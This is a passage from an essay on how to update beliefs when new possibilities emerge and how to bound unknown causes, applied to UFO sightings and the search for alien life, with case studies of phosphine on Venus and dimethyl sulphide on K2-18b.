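Wenmackers and Romeijn's method for new theories follows the same principle. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* illustrates the rule with a cinema that will show either a French or a German film. A person thinks German is twice as probable as French. In one case, the person has considered only thrillers and comedies and then realises that the film could be a drama, which adds a possibility. In the other, the person realises that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, which divides the existing possibilities more finely. Under the rule, German should remain twice as probable as French in both cases.

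Steele and Stefánsson accept that this is often reasonable, but they deny that rationality always requires it. The film of the silent object shows how the rule can fail. Suppose the observer considers N four times as probable as C, and then wonders for the first time whether the air force was holding an exercise that day. This divides each existing explanation into a version with an exercise and a version without, but adds no rival explanation. The observer now remembers that the local hotels were full of aircrew, and thinks an exercise was as likely as not. If fast craft are ten times as common during exercises as on the ordinary days for which the observer chose the priors, the odds in favour of C rise by a factor of 5.5, making C more probable than N, at about 58%.

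The observer had known about the hotels all along, but they seemed irrelevant until the idea of an exercise connected them with the film. This counts against defending the rule by saying that the hotels changed the odds and the new idea did not. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth can change how a person understands the relations between old propositions, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it does not.

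Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that her cases conflate two steps. A person first has to work out what the new set of possibilities is and how the old ones fit into it, and only then can they apply a rule for spreading probability over it. De Canson describes the first step as drawing finer distinctions. On this view, somebody who learns about short stories divides "some other kind of book" into short stories and the rest, just as somebody else might divide poetry into verse and prose poems.

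*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) loosens the original rule so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities that had seemed open. Richard Pettigrew goes further in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*. He applies the main arguments for updating on evidence by Bayes' theorem to awareness growth and finds that they support several different rules, some too weak and some too strong. He concludes that a new idea constrains a person's probabilities much less than new evidence does. Romanovskiy agrees that the original rule has exceptions but would keep it as part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. That seems the best use of the rule. An observer can keep the old odds unless the new idea gives a specific reason to change them, as the exercise did and the dropped frames did not.

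### Recent work on awareness growth

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why a person should keep the old odds after discovering that the old list of possibilities was defective. His agent is unsure which prior to use and always adopts the one it trusts most. Suppose the agent has 90% confidence in a prior that makes two possibilities equally probable, and 10% in a prior that makes the first twice as probable as the second. The agent then becomes aware of something new and must extend both priors to cover it. If the favoured prior can be extended in ten ways and the other in only one, each extension of the favoured prior gets 9% of the confidence, while the single extension of the other gets 10%, so the agent adopts it. The odds the agent acts on change from 1:1 to 2:1, although it followed reverse Bayesianism at every step.

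The example depends on the agent choosing a single prior. If the agent averaged over all the priors instead, the first possibility would have a probability of about 52% both before and after. Schipper's result therefore gives more reason to be wary of picking the most credible model than to object to keeping the odds. He suggests that reverse Bayesianism suits small discoveries but may not suit ideas that transform how somebody sees a subject. In experiments he cites from 2017, researchers could not reject one of the rule's main assumptions, but the participants learned only about extra lottery outcomes.

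New ideas often come from other people, who may have reasons for raising them. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies contracts in which one side can make the other aware of possibilities it had overlooked. It notes a potential objection to applying reverse Bayesianism mechanically in such cases, since that side may choose strategically what to reveal. A contractor who mentions the risk of hidden rot may be preparing to raise the price. Similarly, if the operator of the infrared camera suggested that the recorder had dropped frames, the observer would learn of a new explanation and that the operator had chosen to mention it. The operator might have done so to hide a mistake in estimating the distance.

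*Unintended Consequences* (2026) considers people who use a set of causal models to learn how causes produce effects. They may accept a worse result now to find out which model is right, and after a surprise they may abandon their beliefs and adopt new ones. But in the basic version they are always certain that the truth is among the models they currently hold, however many times they have been wrong. The paper therefore adds a person who knows that some models may be missing but can't name any of them. If she could, she could give them a little probability. The observer with the film would make the same mistake as the people in the basic version if he moved the dropped frames from O onto the list and then set the rest of O to zero.

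## Putting limits on unknown causes

An observer who reserves some probability for causes nobody has proposed has to decide how much. The amount matters most for claims about aliens, because an undiscovered natural process could also account for any observation that known causes can't explain. Records of solved cases and a long search for alternatives can help limit the probability assigned to such a process, but both are less informative about a case that people study because it resisted explanation.

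### Ten to one for aliens

Kipping and Wright advised searchers to look for things that no known process can explain, and then to ask separately whether aliens or an undiscovered process is responsible. Their Alien Hunter's Criterion concerns the second step. Let u be the probability that the cause is an undiscovered process without aliens, given that no known process is the cause. If we leave out the supernatural, aliens have the remaining 1 − u. Let S be the odds, after the evidence, that the cause lies outside the known processes. For each unit of probability that stays with known processes, undiscovered processes then get Su units and aliens get S(1 − u), so

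odds for aliens against everything else = S(1 − u) / (Su + 1)

The best case for aliens is a very large S, meaning that known processes are practically ruled out. The odds then approach (1 − u)/u, which exceeds ten to one, a common threshold for strong evidence, only if u is below 1/11, or about 9%. Odds of 100 to one would need u below about 1%. If S is only 100, u must be below about 8% for the odds to exceed ten to one. If S is 10 or less, they can't exceed ten to one for any value of u.

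Observations that are better at ruling out known causes increase S but do not change u. Kipping and Wright imagine a UFO witness who never makes a mistake. The witness's report proves that an unidentified object was there, but u is now the chance that an unidentified object is something other than aliens. Nobody could put u below 9% just because the witness failed to recognise the object. In the infrared film example, the catch-all (O) had 99 times the prior probability of the exotic craft (X). If everything in O is ordinary, u is 99% even after the observer has ruled out the slow nearby object (N) and the fast conventional craft (C).

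The derivation assumes that the data don't discriminate between aliens and undiscovered processes. Kipping and Wright state this assumption, but they also present the criterion as a firm limit, and it is firm only if the assumption holds. Suppose the data are B times as probable under aliens as under an undiscovered process. The best-case odds become B(1 − u)/u, and ten to one requires

u < B / (B + 10)

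| How strongly the data favour aliens over unknown nature (B) | Highest u that allows ten to one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With u at 99%, the film would have to be about 1,000 times as probable under X as under O. That is impossible, because O would have to give the film a probability below one in 1,000, and dropped frames alone, with a likelihood of 0.9, account for almost a tenth of that reserve.

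B can vary greatly between radio signals. In 1977 a telescope recorded the "Wow!" signal, which occupied a very narrow band of frequencies and never repeated. No known natural process was thought to produce such a signal, but in 2024 researchers proposed that cold hydrogen clouds could. A long message full of information would be much harder to attribute to an undiscovered process, so B would be enormous, even though nobody could calculate it.

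Gases in a planet's atmosphere are weaker evidence. Researchers have found several ways for oxygen, once considered a good sign of life, to build up on a lifeless planet. Oxygen together with methane is stronger evidence, because the two destroy each other and something must keep replacing them. But a telescope that can't separate a planet from its moon might detect oxygen from the planet and methane from the moon when both are lifeless.

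### When nobody knows the rate of confounders

Astronomers hope to examine many planets, and a large survey might seem to solve the problem. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, calculates what such a survey could establish if nobody knows how common confounders are. As in his work with Wright, life produces the chosen sign on a fraction f of planets, and a confounder produces it with probability c. The instrument is perfect, so a planet tests negative only if neither has acted:

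P(negative) = (1 − f) × (1 − c)

He again compares the hypothesis that f is zero with the hypothesis that all values of f up to 1 are equally probable. This time he also treats all values of c as equally probable under both hypotheses.

Suppose that all N planets test positive. Without life, the chance of this is the average of cᴺ over all values of c, which is 1/(N + 1). Allowing for life multiplies that chance by

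1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This sum is the Bayes factor in favour of life, and it grows extremely slowly. NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might examine about 25 planets. If all 25 tested positive, the Bayes factor would be just under 4. Reaching 10 would take 12,366 planets, all testing positive. If all N planets test negative, the Bayes factor against life is N + 1, which reaches 10 after nine planets.

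The two cases differ because a confounder that acts almost everywhere could produce any number of positives, whereas a negative shows that neither life nor a confounder produced the sign on that planet. Mixed results don't help, because a confounder that acts on some planets could explain them too. If 12 of the 25 planets tested positive, a confounder on half of all planets would explain the total well, and the evidence would favour a lifeless sample by about 1.5 to one.

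Kipping also tried two other priors meant to express ignorance, and his approximations give 44 trillion and 67 trillion positives. Including some smaller terms that he drops lowers the first figure to about 400 billion, but no telescope will examine that many planets either.

The requirement falls sharply if somebody can justify an upper limit on c.

| Highest value allowed for c | Unbroken positives needed for strong evidence |
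|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 83 |
| 0.999 | 461 |
| 0.9999 | 2,165 |
| 1 | 12,366 |

Kipping objects that nobody could justify choosing a limit of 0.999 over 0.9999, although the choice changes the required number almost fivefold. For many signs, a limit of 0.9 seems easier to defend, because it only requires that at least one in ten lifeless planets lack the sign. But it would help only if nearly every planet tested positive. A mixed result would be persuasive only if astronomers could limit c to well below the share of planets that tested positive.

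The nine negatives are also weaker evidence than they appear. They count strongly against life because, under Kipping's prior, life produces the sign on half of all planets on average. If the prior limited f to at most 1%, nine negatives would favour a lifeless sample by only about 1.05 to one. They are good evidence that this sign of life is not common, but hardly any evidence that it is absent.

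### Comparing two groups

Medical researchers deal with confounders by using a control group, but astronomers have no set of planets that they know to be lifeless. Kipping suggests dividing the planets into two groups that share the same value of c, but where life may be more common in one than in the other. If there is no life anywhere, the two groups should contain about the same proportion of positives, so a large difference has to come from life.

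With 12 planets in each group, there are 169 possible pairs of totals of positives. Forty pairs (24%) would be strong evidence for life, and 21 would be strong evidence against it. Strong evidence for life requires the groups to differ by at least seven positives, and even that is not always enough. At least 76 planets are needed before half of the possible pairs strongly favour life. The pairs are not equally probable, so 24% is not the chance that a survey of 24 planets will succeed.

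If all 12 planets in one group tested positive and none in the other did, the Bayes factor in favour of life would be about 33,000. That figure depends entirely on the assumption that both groups have the same confounder rate, c. If each group could have its own value of c, with every value equally likely, the same result would favour a lifeless sample by about four to one.

This makes the groups hard to choose. Astronomers could compare planets at temperatures suitable for life with hotter ones, but temperature changes a planet's chemistry and therefore its confounders. A random division would keep c the same, but would also make life equally common in both groups, so the comparison would be useless. Looking for two different signs of life on the same planets doesn't work either, since one unknown process might produce both.

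Kipping tentatively suggests comparing Earth-sized planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on the surface, with others that share the zone with a similar planet. Life might spread between neighbours on rocks thrown up by impacts, which would make it more common in the second group. He sees no obvious reason for confounders to differ between the groups, but admits that suitable pairs may be too rare and that astronomers may misjudge the zone's boundaries. With this comparison, astronomers would have to judge whether confounders are equally common in the two groups instead of how common they are. That is often easier, but an undiscovered process could still favour one group.

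### Counting causes that appeared once

Records of solved cases offer a way to estimate the chance of a new cause without describing it. The mathematician Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Applied to causes, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next case has a new cause ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / number of solved cases

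Suppose investigators have solved 200 sightings, and four of the causes they found account for only one sighting each. The chance that the next sighting has a cause they haven't found before is about 4/200, or 2%.

This is because four of the 200 cases in the file have a cause that appears in none of the other 199. If the cases arrived in random order, each was equally likely to be the last, so there was a 4 in 200 chance that the last one introduced a new cause. The next case should be about as likely to do so.

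An estimate based on four cases is rough, and the true figure could easily be 1% or 4%. The estimate also depends on how investigators define a cause. If they count party balloons, weather balloons and sky lanterns as separate causes, more causes will appear only once. AARO's latest annual report includes one rocket launch and one person wearing a jet pack. If those were the only causes that appeared once among its 117 new cases that were resolved or ready to close, the estimate would be about 1.7%.

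The method assumes that the next case resembles the solved ones, which is false for a case that investigators have already failed to explain. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sightings, 980 have familiar causes and 20 have new ones. Investigators solve 95% of the familiar cases and 20% of the new ones, leaving 49 familiar and 16 new cases unsolved. New causes therefore account for about 25% of the unsolved cases, but only 2% of all sightings. If investigators had solved 99% of the familiar cases, new causes would account for over 60% of the unsolved ones.

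The solved cases can also make new causes seem rarer than they are, because investigators may not recognise an unfamiliar cause and so never record it. Lane made this point about alien craft.

For the filmed object, a Good–Turing estimate could provide a prior for O before anybody calculated the speed. Four causes appeared only once in the 200 sightings, so the estimate would be 2%, about double the prior in the example. If the probability of the speed and the silence together, given O, were 0.1, the posterior for O would be about 15% instead of 8%. The method can't estimate that 0.1 or show whether a new cause would be exotic. The four causes that appeared once might all be unusual balloons.

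### How far has anybody looked?

Researchers who study possible signs of alien life have no record of solved cases to draw on. In *Confidence of Life Detection*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023) argue that these researchers should instead judge how thoroughly the possible non-biological causes have been explored. The lack of a known non-biological cause counts for nothing if nobody has started looking for one, but for a great deal if many teams have looked for decades.

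Past claims suggest that researchers tend to overestimate how thoroughly they have searched for alternative explanations. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton thought that infrared bands in the light from Mars made plant life there "extremely likely". By 1965 researchers had traced the bands to deuterium in Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 a team argued that a Martian meteorite, ALH84001, contained traces of microbes. They accepted that each feature had a possible non-biological explanation, but thought that no single one covered them all. Later studies gradually supplied one, and a 2022 study attributed the evidence to reactions on early Mars between rock, water and carbon dioxide.

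These cases show that people can miss explanations, but not how often this happens, because Vickers and colleagues chose them as examples of missed explanations. Claims about very old fossils on Earth would make a fairer sample, since some of them have survived. One claim still in dispute concerns layered structures in 3.7-billion-year-old rocks in Greenland. In 2016 one team attributed the structures to microbes, and in 2018 another attributed them to deformation and chemical alteration of the rock.

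Vickers and colleagues doubt that Bayes' theorem can help much, because it requires the probability of the evidence if there is no life. Choosing 0.5 for lack of a better figure would be arbitrary. Experts who had not done the research could reasonably say only that the value lies between 0 and 1. Even knowing that researchers had examined half of the possible explanations wouldn't settle the value, since the other half might contain several good explanations or none.

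The rate at which researchers find new mechanisms gives some indication of how many remain unknown. If they keep discovering ways oxygen can form without life, they probably haven't found them all. A long search that found nothing new would be better evidence that the list is complete, but few such searches exist. Dawid and colleagues made the same argument about searches for rival theories. In a 2022 paper on false signs of life on Mars, McMahon and Cosmidis wrote that the subject had received "rather scant and unsystematic attention".

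In *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature*, Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues propose calling an observation a biosignature only if life is a known possible cause and researchers have "reasonably explored and ruled out" the others. Some existing definitions include anything that provides evidence of life, which would have covered the canals that Percival Lowell thought he saw on Mars. NASA's 2003 definition requires that only life could have caused the observation, which nobody can establish while unknown causes remain possible. The proposed definition would have excluded Lowell's canals, although people can still disagree about what counts as reasonable.

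### A scale from one to seven

In 2021 a group of NASA scientists led by James Green proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale to help researchers explain claims of detecting life beyond Earth to the public.

| Level | What researchers must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detected a signal that life is known to produce |
| 2 | Ruled out contamination |
| 3 | Shown or predicted that life could produce the signal in that environment |
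| 4 | Shown that all known non-biological sources are implausible there |
| 5 | Detected a further, independent signal of life |
| 6 | Ruled out the alternatives that others proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Observed further behaviour that the biological explanation predicted |

Vickers and colleagues object to Level 4 because a claim can reach it either after decades of research into non-biological causes, when confidence should be very high, or when hardly anybody has studied them, when confidence should be low. Level 4 could therefore mean two very different things to the public. Level 6 solves part of this problem by requiring time for critics to suggest alternatives, but it too depends on how hard they have tried to find them.

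*Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025) translates the levels into probabilities. In this version, Level 4 requires a low probability that the signal occurs and there is no life, and Level 6 requires a much lower one. A low probability of a false positive does not make life likely if a true positive is even less probable. Suppose a harsh planet has a one in 10,000 chance of life, and life would produce the signal one time in ten. If a lifeless planet of this kind would produce it one time in 1,000, the signal raises the probability of life to only about 1%.

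Arthur and colleagues suggest looking for signs of life in places where lifeless processes would rarely produce them. Liquid water is unremarkable in the middle of the habitable zone, but near the edge it might mean that living things are regulating the planet's temperature. Looking in such places would reduce the number of known confounders, but it would also reduce the prior probability of life, and an unknown process could be regulating the temperature instead.

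Vickers and colleagues would replace the single scale with the confidence ratings used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. IPCC authors judge how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, then combine the two into a rating from low to very high confidence. A committee on alien life could do the same. If other researchers had not yet examined a claim, the committee could answer that it is too early to say.

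This avoids the need for a number that nobody can justify, but it accounts for unknown causes only through the experts' caution. If the experts all overlook the same mechanism, their agreement doesn't make that mechanism less probable. Vickers and colleagues recognise that a whole field could be overconfident, and recommend that scientists work more closely with historians and philosophers who know about past mistakes.

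### Phosphine on Venus

In 2020 Jane Greaves and colleagues reported about 20 parts per billion of phosphine, a compound of phosphorus and hydrogen, in the clouds of Venus, though later reprocessing of the data lowered the figure to a few parts per billion. Some researchers had proposed phosphine as a sign of life on rocky planets because they knew of no other source there. Calculations soon suggested that known processes on Venus could not produce the reported amount.

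Astronomers still disagree about whether Venus's clouds contain phosphine. Space Daily's *Scientists reported phosphine in Venus's clouds in 2020* (2026) describes new observations by the JCMT-Venus programme that found the signal again with far more data. But the teams behind the detections overlap, and the instruments could be producing a false signal. More data reduce random noise, but they don't remove an error that affects every observation, just as thousands of extra card guesses could not rule out dishonest records. *Probing Exoplanetary Chemistry with Ariel* (2026), a paper on a planned European space telescope, still calls the detection "highly controversial".

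Kipping lists three non-biological routes, proposed between 2021 and 2024, that could explain the phosphine if it is real. In one, volcanoes bring up phosphorus compounds called phosphides, which react to form phosphine. In the other two, highly reactive molecules convert oxidised phosphorus to phosphine, in one case aided by sunlight. These proposals show that the original list was incomplete. According to Space Daily, however, nobody has yet shown that any known non-biological process can produce the claimed amounts.

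Arthur and colleagues cautiously accept the detection and think the claim arguably reaches Level 4, but not Level 5, because nobody has found a second, independent sign of life. They note that Venus's extreme heat and harsh chemistry make life there improbable to begin with. Scientists know very little about the chemistry of the planet's clouds, so an undiscovered reaction seems more likely than organisms. A spacecraft that sampled the clouds could confirm that the gas is there and look for other products of life.

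### Dimethyl sulphide on K2-18b

The planet K2-18b has about 8.6 times the Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius, and it orbits a small, cool star. When it passes in front of the star, gases in its atmosphere absorb some of the starlight, which lets the James Webb Space Telescope look for them. In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported possible traces of dimethyl sulphide, dimethyl disulphide or both. On Earth, most dimethyl sulphide comes from living things, especially marine plankton.

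The spectrum does not single out that gas. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (2026) tested many molecules against five versions of the spectrum, which two groups had extracted from the telescope's data in different ways. The table shows the lowest value for each group's versions from some of these tests, converted to Bayes factors for adding each molecule to the model.

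| Molecule | Madhusudhan's team | Independent reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Dimethyl sulphide | 9 | 18 |
| Diethyl sulphide | 8 | 30 |
| Chloroethane | 25 | 8 |
| Ethyl mercaptan | 5 | 450 |
| Octane | 2 | 40 |

Only the first three molecules have a Bayes factor above about 7 in all five versions. This supports dimethyl sulphide, but the other two do about as well, and ethyl mercaptan does far better in one group's versions and worse in the other's. Someone who tested only dimethyl sulphide could truthfully report that the data favoured it, just as the filmed object's speed favoured an exotic craft over a misjudged distance. To choose among molecules that fit equally well, we have to use their priors, which depend on what chemistry is plausible on a planet unlike any in the Solar System.

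The result also depends on the rest of the model. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which adding dimethyl sulphide gave a Bayes factor of only 1.3, and another in which propyne, a simple hydrocarbon, did better.

Even a certain detection of dimethyl sulphide would not establish life, because researchers have found the gas in a comet and have made it in the laboratory by shining ultraviolet light on mixtures of simpler gases. The planet may not be habitable either. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) explains that the planet's density fits an ocean of molten rock under a thick hydrogen atmosphere as well as other structures, and that researchers dispute whether the planet could have formed with enough water for an ocean. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional*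 (2026) argues for a water ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere, but acknowledges uncertainty about whether a thin layer of hydrogen could survive so close to the star.

The claim is therefore true only if the signal is real, the molecule is correctly identified and its source is biological. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability of life would be 12.5%. The chances for the last two are probably below 50%.

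Most specialists were sceptical from the start. *We Surveyed Scientists About Aliens. Their Answers Were Revealing* (Vickers, ScienceAlert, 2026) reports two surveys of astrobiologists. The second was about Cheyava Falls, a Martian rock with ring-shaped mineral spots of a kind that microbes often produce on Earth.

| Had scientists probably found alien life? | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
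| Agreed | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagreed | about 65% | 44.6% |
| Of whom strongly | 35.1% | 11.1% |

Vickers suggests that the difference may reflect the kind of evidence, since a rover can examine a rock directly. The surveys measure agreement, which an IPCC-style rating needs, and for K2-18b they would support a rating of low confidence. But Vickers and colleagues ran them within days of each announcement, and they argue in their own proposal that agreement means little until other researchers have had time to examine a claim. Repeating the K2-18b survey now would show how much the later analyses have changed people's minds.
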